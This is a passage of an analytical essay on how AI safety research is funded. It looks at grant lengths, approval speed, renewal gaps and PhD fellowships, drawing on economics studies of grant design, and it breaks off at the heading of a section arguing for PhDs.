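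Coefficient Giving says it has removed steps especially for grants that are clearly above its standard. This is risky because the person who calls a grant clear is often the person who found the project, encouraged the founder to be more ambitious and helped write the plan. The AI Security Institute keeps its research sponsors off the final panel for this reason. Under Coefficient Giving's new rule, the one remaining approver is the only independent check, and must be willing to refuse a colleague. Staff could also fully investigate a random sample of grants after payment, which would show what the shorter check misses without delaying anybody.

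A few more days of checks may reveal that a budget is inflated, that another funder has already paid or that a former colleague has a serious complaint. They are less likely to correct a mistaken view of what an organisation will become. During the argument over hiring, one critic said that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Whether or not that is fair, the objection depends largely on what OpenAI did in later years, which another approver with the same view of AI would probably not have foreseen.

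## Have AI safety grants become shorter?

The grants Coefficient Giving has announced have not become shorter, even though it now approves grants faster. Individuals usually get short grants, but they already did in 2022, so the recent shortening of AI timelines can't be the reason.

### Grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund's public list of grants from January 2022 to April 2023 is the best record of how long individuals' grants last. In that list, 96 entries give a length of support for one person or a small team. The count below excludes events, organisations and equipment.

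| Length of support | 2022 | January to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 2 | 6 |
| 3 to 5 months | 15 | 13 |
| 6 months | 17 | 12 |
| 7 to 11 months | 3 | 3 |
| 12 months | 14 | 5 |
| Over 12 months | 3 | 3 |

The median grant lasted six months in both periods. The share lasting longer fell from 37 percent to 26 percent, but with so few grants the difference could easily be due to chance. The fund was also short of money by 2023, which gave it a reason to make smaller commitments whatever its managers thought about AI.

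Many of the short grants paid for retraining or a first attempt at research, and a few months may be enough to find out whether the work suits someone. Others covered gaps between jobs, such as $12,000 for two months' living expenses for someone waiting to join an American think tank. Researchers with a track record could get longer grants. John Wentworth received $180,000 for a year, and Vanessa Kosoy received half the pay for two years of mathematical work on alignment, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paying the other half.

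A series of short grants can also provide long-term support. The fund paid Alexander Turner in 2020 for research on why AI systems might seek power, and approved further grants in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Oliver Habryka, who assessed these grants, disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions, but kept supporting him because the work turned out to be more interesting than he had expected. Repeated review worked well here because it gave a sceptical funder new evidence, but Turner could count on only one grant at a time.

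Later evidence is more limited. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of borderline cases from 2024, still begins with a six-month stipend for independent research. Early in 2025, the fund's application form ruled out any grant ending after 31 August of that year. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024) had promised payment in April, so a grant from that round could have lasted five months at most. One project manager with several funders wondered whether to spend the fund's money first, in case any balance had to be returned in August.

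The fund lifted the restriction in February, before applications closed. A commenter asked why the restriction had existed, but got no answer. The reason was probably administrative, because a single end date for every project would be an odd response to AI timelines.

Most one-line project descriptions on Manifund don't say how long the funding would last. One exception is a request from two researchers for a month's funding before a training programme began. No list comparable to the old fund's exists for 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives typical grant amounts but no lengths. If EA Funds added lengths to the new fund's quarterly reports, donors could compare its grants with the old fund's.

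### Grants to organisations

Organisations get longer grants, and the amounts have grown. In November 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align AI with human interests, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. In its 2024 call for work on AI governance, Open Philanthropy described typical first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research, it expected single projects to take between six months and two years. Open Philanthropy lists a $680,000 grant to the academic Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks, which at two years is at the top of that range.

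In September 2025 it went further and recommended nearly $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant was for additional technical researchers, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. The grant made up most of the funding announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

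In 2026, Redwood Research received a two-year grant and Epoch AI received a three-year renewal. Epoch's renewal is worth more than double what Coefficient Giving had given Epoch over the previous four years.

Coefficient Giving has not published the length of its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* doesn't give it either. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research, announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of the total, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. If Resolution spent at Redwood's rate of about $35 million a year, the guaranteed part would last about three years and the whole grant about four and a half. These estimates are rough, because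 a new organisation takes time to reach that rate and Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit salaries and buy a lot of computing power.

Some funders from outside the field still commit for a year at a time. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two 12-month grants for meetings on AI risk between leading scientists, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

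### Terms for university researchers

The Alignment Project had some of the shortest terms of any large programme. The AI Security Institute recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* required costs to be in proportion to the shorter period. The shorter period may have more to do with the budget calendar than with AI timelines. The UK government's financial year ends on 31 March, four months after a project could have started if the institute had made its decisions on schedule.

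Schmidt Sciences appears to offer much more time. Its main AI safety call invited projects of one to three years, whether they cost less than $1 million or more than $5 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). Its separate interpretability call, which Tel Aviv University advertised to its researchers in *Request for Proposals* (2026), had the same range of durations.

However, Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Later gifts depend on progress and "are not assured", so a three-year project funded this way has a grant duration of one year.

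| Grant or programme | Date | Amount | Published length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 2022 | $1.25m | 2 years |
| Open Philanthropy, first governance grants | 2024 | $200,000 to $2m a year | 1 to 2 years |
| Open Philanthropy, single technical projects | 2025 | Usually $50,000 to $5m | 6 months to 2 years |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | $28.7m | 3 years |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | £50,000 to £1m | 6 to 24 months; 4 to 6 if the institute paid directly |
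| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70m | 2 years |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68m | 3 years |
| Resolution | 2026 | $108m, plus up to $52m | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, main AI safety call | 2026 | Up to $5m or more | 1 to 3 years, committed a year at a time |

This record doesn't support the belief that short timelines have shortened grants, but it can't rule it out. Funders publicise their largest commitments, so a cut in the length of ordinary grants might go unnoticed. The recipients have also changed. Epoch's three-year grant was a renewal for a group that Coefficient Giving had funded for years, and FAR.AI had also received earlier support. As more organisations build a track record, average grant length could rise even if the funder became more cautious with new applicants. A proper test would track the lengths of first grants and renewals separately, using every grant Coefficient Giving has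 made since about 2020. Its staff could do this from their own files.

### Applying again in month two

Renewing a grant takes longer than the wait for a decision, because the researcher also has to write the application. If writing takes a month and the funder then takes three months to decide, the researcher has to start four months before the money runs out to avoid a gap in pay.

| Grant length | Start writing at the end of | Months of writing over three years | Chance of three years' support if each renewal succeeds 80 percent of the time |
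|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 1 year | Month 8 | 3 | 64% |
| 3 years | Month 32 | 1 | 100% |

The figures in the third column are based on writing full-time and include the application for whatever comes after the three years. Those in the last column depend on the funder keeping its promise.

A reviewer who sees only two months of new work mostly has to judge the same record as last time. Faster decisions help a good deal. If the funder answered in two weeks, a researcher on a six-month grant could wait until the middle of month 5 to reapply. That is 75 percent of the way through the grant, compared with 67 percent for someone on a one-year grant with a slow funder.

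Fast renewals help much less with hiring. If it takes three months to recruit a colleague, the new person joins a six-month project just after the renewal application has gone in and has only three months of guaranteed work. A one-year grant allows a nine-month contract, with five months before the next application has to be written. A three-year grant allows a 33-month contract.

Some universities can't offer even a nine-month contract on these terms. Applicants told Schmidt Sciences that their institutions must have several years of funding in hand before they can appoint a postdoc, in some cases because of national law. Schmidt Sciences is willing to pay for those posts in advance if the university proves the rule exists, but it does not promise extra time to projects that recruit late.

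Leases create the same difficulty. A six-month grant covers only half the rent on a one-year lease signed at its start, while a three-year grant would fully cover a one-year lease signed as late as month 24. Grant rules can also discourage purchases that would outlast the project. The AI Security Institute would not pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ended, and generally excluded staff training because it expected teams to have the skills already. These rules sensibly avoid waste on a single project, but under them a group funded by successive six-month grants could never buy equipment or train staff for the long term.

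### Combining a quick decision with a long commitment

A funder can let work begin before it finishes its review. For example, if a three-year project costs $900,000, the funder could pay $75,000 within a week, enough for three months, and decide on the rest during that time. With a three-year median timeline, starting three months earlier saves 5.6 percent of the project's value. If the funder then rejects one project in ten, it loses an average of $7,500 per project, or 0.8 percent of the cost. This works best for people who are ready to start. Someone with a permanent job would probably wait for the full decision before resigning.

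Funders can also commit a large sum but make part of it conditional. Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Making a third of the grant conditional may have made such a quick decision easier, since much of the uncertainty about a new organisation is whether it can hire the people it wants. Both sides can check that within a year or so, and Resolution does not have to produce a particular scientific result to receive that third.

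Conditions tied to research results are harder to set well. Schmidt Sciences bases each year's gift on progress towards the goals in the original proposal. This protects it against teams that do nothing, but it also gives a team that discovers in the first year that its idea is wrong a reason to continue. A funder could reduce this problem by counting a well-documented failure and a new plan as progress.

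Recipients of the AI Security Institute's milestone payments also have to cover their costs first. An average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000, spread over a year, is £37,500 a month. If the institute takes a month to check each report, it will owe the recipient about £75,000, or two months of spending, at a time. A university can cover that easily, but a nonprofit with two employees may not be able to. The institute would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. It could also end the funding, or ask for part of it back, if a team had no valid reason for failing to finish.

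Early renewal decisions give researchers more security without a long commitment. Suppose a funder makes a two-year grant, then decides by the end of the first year whether to add a third, and repeats this every year. The researcher has at least a year of funding left at each decision, and the funder never commits more than two years ahead. The funder reviews the grant once a year, as it would with one-year grants. The only extra cost comes when it decides to stop, because it still has to pay for the year already promised.

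A final grant to wind down the work is a cheaper version of the same idea. Coefficient Giving's farm animal team often gives departing grantees another year of funding. For an individual on one-year grants, six months might be enough to finish a paper and find a job. If the funder stops supporting one person in ten each year, guaranteeing those people six months' pay adds 5 percent to its costs. Grantees whose funding is renewed benefit too, because they don't have to start looking for other work in month 8 in case they are turned down. Funders should announce the guarantee in advance, because researchers who don't know about it will start looking anyway.

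### How reliable is a promise?

All these arrangements depend on the funder still having the money and staff to honour its commitments. The FTX Future Fund lost both after its parent company collapsed. Its team became unable to process payments, and all of them resigned on 10 November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

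A longer grant from the fund would not have helped anyone whose money had not arrived. Someone with a year's pay in the bank was much better off than someone with a three-year award paid in annual instalments, although the administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes demand money back. Instalments protect the funder if a project goes badly, but they leave the researcher exposed if the funder stops paying. Researchers whose funder relies on one company or donor for its income therefore have good reason to prefer more of the money at the start.

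FTX's collapse also hurt people who had never applied to it for funding. With less money available in the field, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. It estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve and had been spending about that much every month. It put on hold the weakest 40 percent or so of the grants it still wanted to make, and at least one applicant waited about four months without being told, despite sending two emails. A fund with only a month's spending in reserve can't safely promise anyone three years of support.

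The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund was a milder case, and a lack of money does not seem to have caused it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects that used AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years, and aimed to answer applicants within six to eight weeks. It stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, while it was still reviewing proposals, it announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

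Coefficient Giving contacted all the applicants and kept evaluating their proposals. It was free to change its priorities, and nobody with a signed grant appears to have lost it. But applicants had spent time on proposals expecting to compete for a certain amount of money. Anyone who receives a two-year grant from this call will also have to seek a renewal in 2028, when the team that chose the project will probably no longer be making forecasting grants.

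The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, so its grantees will have to seek further funding elsewhere. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh promised to answer everyone with an open application and to tell applicants if the fund forwarded theirs. A researcher whose six-month grant ends this winter can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, but its staff will be new to the work. Parikh will advise them, which may preserve some of the old fund's knowledge.

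Funders could make their promises easier to judge by publishing, with each grant, how long they intend to support the work and how much of that time they have already set money aside for. For a typical three-year project at Schmidt Sciences, the figures would be three years and one year. This would help researchers decide whom to hire, how long a lease to sign and when to start looking for another funder.

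## Do longer grants change what researchers attempt?

Economists have good theoretical reasons to expect longer grants to encourage riskier research, but they have found little evidence that extra length does so on its own. Three years of guaranteed money lets a researcher hire people and sign a lease, and many funders hope it also leads to riskier work. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) quotes the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of American biomedical research, which extended its grants from five to seven years because it thought stable support would let scientists take more risk.

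### Why early failure matters

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but strongly advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011, *Incentives and Creativity*). NIH funded him anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project, though most scientists in his position would probably have taken the reviewers' advice. By his own account, he would have lost the grant without strong results in time. He got them within four years, and NIH renewed the grant with the comment "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". He later shared a Nobel Prize.

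*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this kind of choice mathematically. Someone works for two periods and in each one uses either a familiar method with a known success rate or a new method. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds in the first period, it becomes more likely than the familiar one to succeed in the second.

Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time, and a new one has a 40 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works. A researcher with time for only one project should use the familiar method. With time for two, the familiar method gives one success on average, while trying the new method first, and going back if it fails, gives 1.1. With time for three, the averages are 1.5 and 1.8. But if the funder stops paying after a failed first project, the researcher has a 50 percent chance of keeping the grant with the familiar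 method and only 40 percent with the new one. Someone who mainly wants to stay employed will choose the familiar method, even though the funder would get more successes on average if the researcher tried the new one first and had time for further projects.

Manso then works out how an employer who cannot see which method a worker uses should pay for results. If the employer wants the familiar method, a series of short contracts works as well as one long contract. If it wants the new method, it should pay nothing for early success, which is more likely with the familiar method, and reward later success. For very risky work, it may even have to reward early failure. Short contracts cannot reproduce this because the employer must pay for results as each contract ends, and paying for early success encourages the familiar method while paying for early failure encourages the worker to do nothing.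 If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will persuade the worker to try it.

Besides a long contract, workers need prompt feedback so they can abandon bad ideas, and they need to believe that their employer will tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that aimed for 30 percent of its experiments to fail. Only 10 percent failed in the first year, and the team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. Grantees may be just as slow to believe a funder who says it will tolerate failure.

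The threat of losing the money is also useful in Manso's model because it stops people from idling. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a review of the theory, emphasises how effective it can be to pay grants in stages. Staged payments need not discourage exploration if the funder counts a well-documented failure as progress. Idling may also be a smaller problem in research than in the model, because many scientists are curious and want to make a name for themselves.

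### The Howard Hughes comparison

Manso and two co-authors looked for these effects among American life scientists by comparing those whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similar scientists who relied mainly on NIH funding.

HHMI's terms were close to the ones Manso recommends. Most appointments lasted five years. HHMI chose people instead of projects, so scientists could change subject whenever they liked. The first renewal was lenient. HHMI dropped 15.5 percent of scientists after their first term and 28 percent of the remainder after their second, and the scientists' output predicted who would stay only at the second review. Anyone it dropped received two more years of funding. HHMI made longer commitments than NIH and also decided faster, taking six weeks over a renewal compared with at least three months at NIH.

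HHMI appointees were already exceptional, so a fair comparison is difficult. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 appointees and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but needed NIH grants because the prizes were small. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, field, sex and other characteristics. They removed four appointees whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment, leaving 417 scientists. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees and measured how much each group's output changed.

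By this method, appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent. The number in the most cited 5 percent of life science papers rose by 55 percent, and the number in the top 1 percent by 97 percent. Appointees also published 35 percent more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything the same scientist had published before. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as evidence that appointees took more risks, since a panel that had merely picked rising stars should not have produced more failures. But with 39 percent more papers overall, 35 percent more flops is roughly what one would expect if the share of flops had not changed. The increase in very highly cited papers is much stronger evidence.

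The appointees also changed direction a little more than the prize winners did. Of the subject keywords on the appointees' later papers, 8.5 percent had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prize winners. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the overlap was about a tenth lower for the appointees.

The delay before any difference appeared may matter more to a funder with short timelines than any of these figures. The two groups' output was about the same for three years after appointment, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five. With a three-year median timeline, there is only a 31 to 40 percent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. Some of the delay is probably specific to biology, where a scientist who changes subject may have to learn to work with a new organism.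 Some HHMI scientists also told Azoulay and colleagues that they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, which suggests they did not fully trust the lenient review until they had been through it.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from grant length. HHMI gave its scientists more money, and per dollar they published no more than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI's scientists also had more freedom, better feedback and more prestige, although Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that the prestige had little effect on citations. They may also have attracted better students. The 73 HHMI appointees trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners they were compared with trained 90. And HHMI's panel may have been good at choosing people who were about to do something new anyway.

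The difference in length may not have been large. Azoulay and colleagues give three years as the typical length of the main NIH research grant, the R01, but a later study of NIH renewals gives four to five. If the later figure also held in the 1990s, HHMI's first term was hardly longer than an NIH grant, and HHMI funding was more secure because of the lenient review and the two years of final funding.

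### Grants of random length

To isolate the effect of grant length, a funder would have to vary it at random, which would be very expensive with real grants. Myers and Tham, two economists at Harvard, instead used hypothetical grants in a survey. They emailed about 130,000 professors at the largest American research universities. Only 4,175, about 3 percent, gave usable answers, but their publication and grant records were similar to everyone else's.

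Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked, with a random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). The professors then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The last two columns below apply Myers and Tham's estimates to the whole range of grants, assuming each doubling has the same effect.

| Change | Share who chose it | Effect of ten years instead of two | Effect of $2 million instead of $100,000 |
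|---|---|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61% | +3 points | +8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +2 points | +5 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −9 points | −7 points |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +1 point | −5 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +3 points | −1 point |

Myers and Tham tested ten effects, and only three remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Longer grants and larger grants each made professors less interested in speed, and larger grants also made them more interested in expanding their existing work. Small grants may therefore be at least as good as large ones for getting people to try a new subject.

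Longer grants did not noticeably increase the average professor's interest in risky projects. But among professors with tenure, who made up 59 percent of the sample, each doubling of grant length raised that interest by about seven percentage points more than it did among those without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure face reviews so soon that a few more years of grant money make little difference to them.

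When funders change the length or size of a grant, they typically do so by 15 to 30 percent. Myers and Tham calculate that such changes would shift professors' choices by only one or two percentage points. AI safety funders face a larger choice, between grants of six months and three years. By the same formula, choosing the longer grant would reduce the share of people who put speed first or second by about ten percentage points. This is an extrapolation, though, because the shortest grant in the survey lasted two years.

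Less interest in speed is a drawback when timelines are short. With a three-year median timeline, a two-year project would lose about 4.5 percent of its expected value if a researcher with a secure grant took 10 percent longer to finish it. The survey covered priorities, not pace, so it does not show that anyone would slow down by that much. Some of the hurry may also be wasteful, because Myers and Tham think much of the racing in science is for money.

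### How much money is an extra year worth?

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked each professor what size would make a longer grant as attractive as a shorter one of a stated size. On average, the shorter grant was worth $782,000 over three and a half years, and the longer one lasted eight years. The average answer was $607,000, so professors would give up about $39,000 in funding for each extra year.

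Myers and Tham fitted these answers to a formula for the value of a grant:

value = *α* × *A*^*γ* × *D*^(1−*γ*)

*A* is the amount of money, *D* is the number of years, and *α* is how much a researcher values grants in general. The exponent *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of money. If *γ* is 0.8, doubling the money makes a grant 74 percent more valuable (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), while doubling the length makes it 15 percent more valuable. A 1 percent increase in money is then worth about as much as a 4 percent increase in length.

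Myers and Tham estimated *γ* at 0.77, which implies that a professor with the average shorter grant would give up about $57,000, or 7 percent of the money, for one more year. Leaving out the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time lowers the figure to $34,000. Myers and Tham summarise the result as roughly $50,000 for each extra year.

These professors' universities paid most of their salaries, with only about $25,000 of an average $157,000 coming from grants. They also already had an average of $430,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years. If *γ* is 0.8, the formula implies that someone with a one-year grant of $100,000 would be equally happy with $84,000 spread over two years. It clearly does not describe an independent researcher who lives on the grant, because that change would cut their annual pay by 58 percent.

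It is harder to say whether independent researchers care more or less about grant length than professors do. In the survey, professors who disliked risk or had more trouble raising money elsewhere cared more about length relative to money, and both descriptions fit many independent researchers. But professors who drew more of their salary from grants cared more about money. An AI safety funder could learn more by asking its own applicants whether they would prefer, say, $100,000 for one year or $180,000 for two.

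### Changing who applies

Longer grants may change how a funder's current researchers work, or they may change who applies. Myers and Tham measured the first effect by giving every professor a hypothetical grant, and found it small. They think the effect on who applies is probably larger, because professors varied widely in how much they valued length. The fifth of professors with the strongest preference for time would give up $71,000 for an extra year, while the fifth with the strongest preference for money would give up only $44,000.

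For example, suppose longer grants make every recipient two percentage points more likely to choose a risky project. Suppose they also attract new applicants, who win a fifth of the grants and are 30 points more likely to choose risky projects than the people they replace. The new applicants would raise the share of risky projects by six points, three times as much as the change in behaviour. These numbers are invented, and Myers and Tham did not observe who would apply for grants. But in AI safety, longer grants could plausibly attract senior researchers who will not give up a permanent job for six months' pay.

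In 2015 one NIH institute introduced grants that, by Myers and Tham's estimate, last about 30 percent longer than usual but provide 10 to 20 percent less money. Some scientists welcomed the stability. In a conference presentation of *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Tham and Myers (2023) quoted one who could now make commitments to new postdocs even towards the end of a grant. Others feared that they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that replacing the usual grant with the new one would change a recipient's choices by only about one percentage point, so any larger effect would have to come from attracting different people.

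A funder that wants more ambitious research from its existing grantees should therefore not expect much from adding a few months to each grant. If it wants to attract people who don't currently apply, it has to announce the longer terms before they decide whether to do so. A surprise extension after selection can still help the grantee, but it comes too late to affect who applies.

### What happens when a renewal is late

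Longer grants also mean fewer renewals, and so fewer chances of a gap in funding. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used payment records from 31 American universities to study laboratories whose R01 grants were expiring. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the sample, but the new money started more than 30 days late for a little over 20 percent of them.

When renewal was late, laboratories with only one such grant spent 96 percent less at the lowest point than laboratories whose renewals were on time, and 52 percent less over 16 months. It took them about nine months to catch up. In the month after the grant expired, they paid 87 percent fewer people. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending fairly stable, although they paid 22 percent fewer people that month.

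A year after the grant expired, postdocs from single-grant laboratories with late renewals were 13 percentage points less likely to be on the payroll of any research grant at the university, and graduate students were six points less likely. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham and three co-authors found that a late renewal made the staff of single-grant laboratories three percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely to have no job in the United States. It also cut earnings by 20 percent, with the largest losses among trainees. Neither effect appeared in laboratories with several grants.

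The damage to staff is better established than any damage to research. Tham found almost no effect on publications, but does not think the estimates are precise enough to settle the matter. Scientists may have used the time to write up old results, or their universities may have lent them money. NIH may also have renewed the best projects first, although that would tend to make late renewals look more harmful than they were.

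Funders can control part of the problem. During the American government shutdowns of the 1996 financial year, the National Cancer Institute renewed more than 40 percent of its grants late, while the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, also part of NIH, renewed just over 10 percent late. Late funding is still a concern in American science. Riddle (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is finding new ways to withhold federal funding for science* that Congress restored billions of dollars of research funding early in the year, but that science advocates accuse the administration of finding other ways to hold it back.

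If each renewal in AI safety had a one in five chance of a gap like this, a researcher on one-year grants would have a 36 percent chance of at least one gap in three years. The chance would be 67 percent on six-month grants and zero on a three-year grant. Independent researchers and small nonprofits are in a similar position to the single-grant laboratories, but they have no university that can offer a teaching post or a loan.

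Tham's results also suggest a way to get some of this security without long grants. Two funders could each pay half of a researcher's costs, with end dates six months apart. If one renewal were late, the researcher would still have half the money. However, this would double the number of applications to write unless the second funder accepted the first one's form.

### Researchers without tenure

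Hardly any independent AI safety researchers have anything like tenure. On a pessimistic reading of the survey, longer grants will not make them bolder, because without tenure they will still need results to show at renewal.

The finding can also support the opposite conclusion. An assistant professor with a ten-year grant still faces a tenure review soon, and the grant cannot delay it. An independent researcher usually has no other employer, so a three-year grant is also a three-year job and may provide the security that the assistant professors lacked.

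Evidence from Europe favours the optimistic reading. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes Veugelers and colleagues' study of the European Research Council, which gives large grants to individual scientists. Early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to do risky research than those who were rejected, but the study found no such effect for established scientists. This is almost the reverse of Myers and Tham's result. A large grant may do more for an early-career scientist's career than for an established one's. However, winners also gained money and prestige, so the comparison has the same weakness as the HHMI study.

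Research on job security gives weaker support. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that American academics publish more novel work and a smaller share of highly cited papers after tenure. This is what one would expect if security encourages risk, but there is no sharp break at tenure, and people may simply change as they get older. Steady funding does not always go with novelty either. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that papers from competitive grants tend to be more novel than papers from block funding, which institutions receive without competing for each project. For early-career and lower-status researchers, however, competitive funding went with less novelty, perhaps because proposing unusual work is riskier for them.

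A three-year grant probably encourages an independent researcher to try harder problems, at least in the first year or two. The effect is likely weaker if the funder judges the renewal mainly on published results. HHMI's lenient first review and two years of final funding may therefore be as worth copying as its five-year terms.

No funder appears to have tested grant length with a randomised trial. The British government set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to run experiments on research funding, but the early results described by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are about ways of choosing projects. AI safety funders could run a trial by selecting people for one-year grants and then giving a random half of them two years. They would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who chose a risky project.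 The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, so several funders would have to take part. Repeating Myers and Tham's survey with independent researchers would be much cheaper, and it could include the six-month and one-year grants that many of them receive.

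## Does it still make sense to fund a PhD?

A doctoral fellowship is among the longest commitments an AI safety funder makes to one person. A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and students have to apply most of a year before it starts. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), a post for junior AI safety researchers, appeared a few weeks before the common American deadline of 15 December. Anyone who missed that deadline would normally have to start in September 2026 instead of around September 2025, even if a funder could decide in two days.

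The student accepts a modest stipend and, in American programmes, may spend much of the first year or two taking classes. The supervisor has to advise the student throughout the degree. Some supervisors pay students from a research grant, and those students must work on the grant's subject. A funder that pays the student directly removes this restriction, but it has to promise several years of money based on an application and a few references.

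### Who has paid for AI safety PhDs

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported a new class of machine learning students each year from 2018 to 2022. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) advertised tuition, fees and a $40,000 annual stipend for up to five years, with possible renewal. Open Philanthropy chose four students from 397 applicants that year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022), the 2022 class had 11 students and cost about $1.84 million, with the Future of Life Institute paying half the cost for five of them. Across the four classes from 2019 to 2022, Open Philanthropy committed about $7.5 million to 33 students, or roughly $226,000 each. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no later class.

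The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, runs a similar programme named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs. It names 17 fellows, eight from the class of 2022. Fellows must agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they take a job at a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among these companies.

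The Future of Life Institute is not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship this autumn. The last round closed in November 2025. According to the institute's *Fellowships*, the pause also covers its postdoctoral and governance fellowships, and there is no date for reopening them. The institute says it wants to reassess the programme's direction but does not mention AI timelines. It still says on the same page that AI safety research may take decades to complete.

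Students can still apply elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact with each other and with people, chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applicants this year, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* lists funding of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, excluding tuition.

Coefficient Giving no longer seems to run a dedicated fellowship for AI students, but its *Career development and transition funding* still covers PhDs, as well as career changes lasting a few months. It accepts applications at any time and aims to answer within six weeks. Cecil Abungu received a grant in 2020 to move from constitutional law into AI governance, and a second grant in late 2021 for a PhD at Cambridge.

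### The case against

A researcher who quit an AI safety PhD in Germany argues in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* that three to seven years is a long time if timelines may be short, especially for someone who mainly wants skills or credibility. The researcher also thinks that most academic papers have no effect outside academia. People inside an AI company hear about urgent safety problems as they arise and can implement their own solutions, while a doctoral student may spend years on a problem that seemed important from outside.

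Universities also have much less computing power than companies, and academics usually can't inspect the inner workings of the most advanced models. When a commenter asked how much this mattered, the former student called it a medium-sized problem. Students can often show that an idea works on a small model, but somebody with a larger budget then has to like it enough to try it at full scale. Benchmarks, theory and much interpretability work are less affected, but the former student still regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

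Funders could fix part of this by giving students more money for computing. The Buterin fellowship's $10,000 research fund would pay for about three weeks of the computing that Anthropic gives each of its short-term fellows. A larger allowance would help with experiments on public models, but it would not give students access to unreleased ones.

The former student also complains that PhD students often work alone, see their supervisor perhaps once a week, and wait months to learn whether a project has succeeded, and that many become unhappy. The former student points out that the people who lead interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. This shows that researchers can succeed without a PhD, but two cases are too few to estimate how often those who try succeed.

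### The case for

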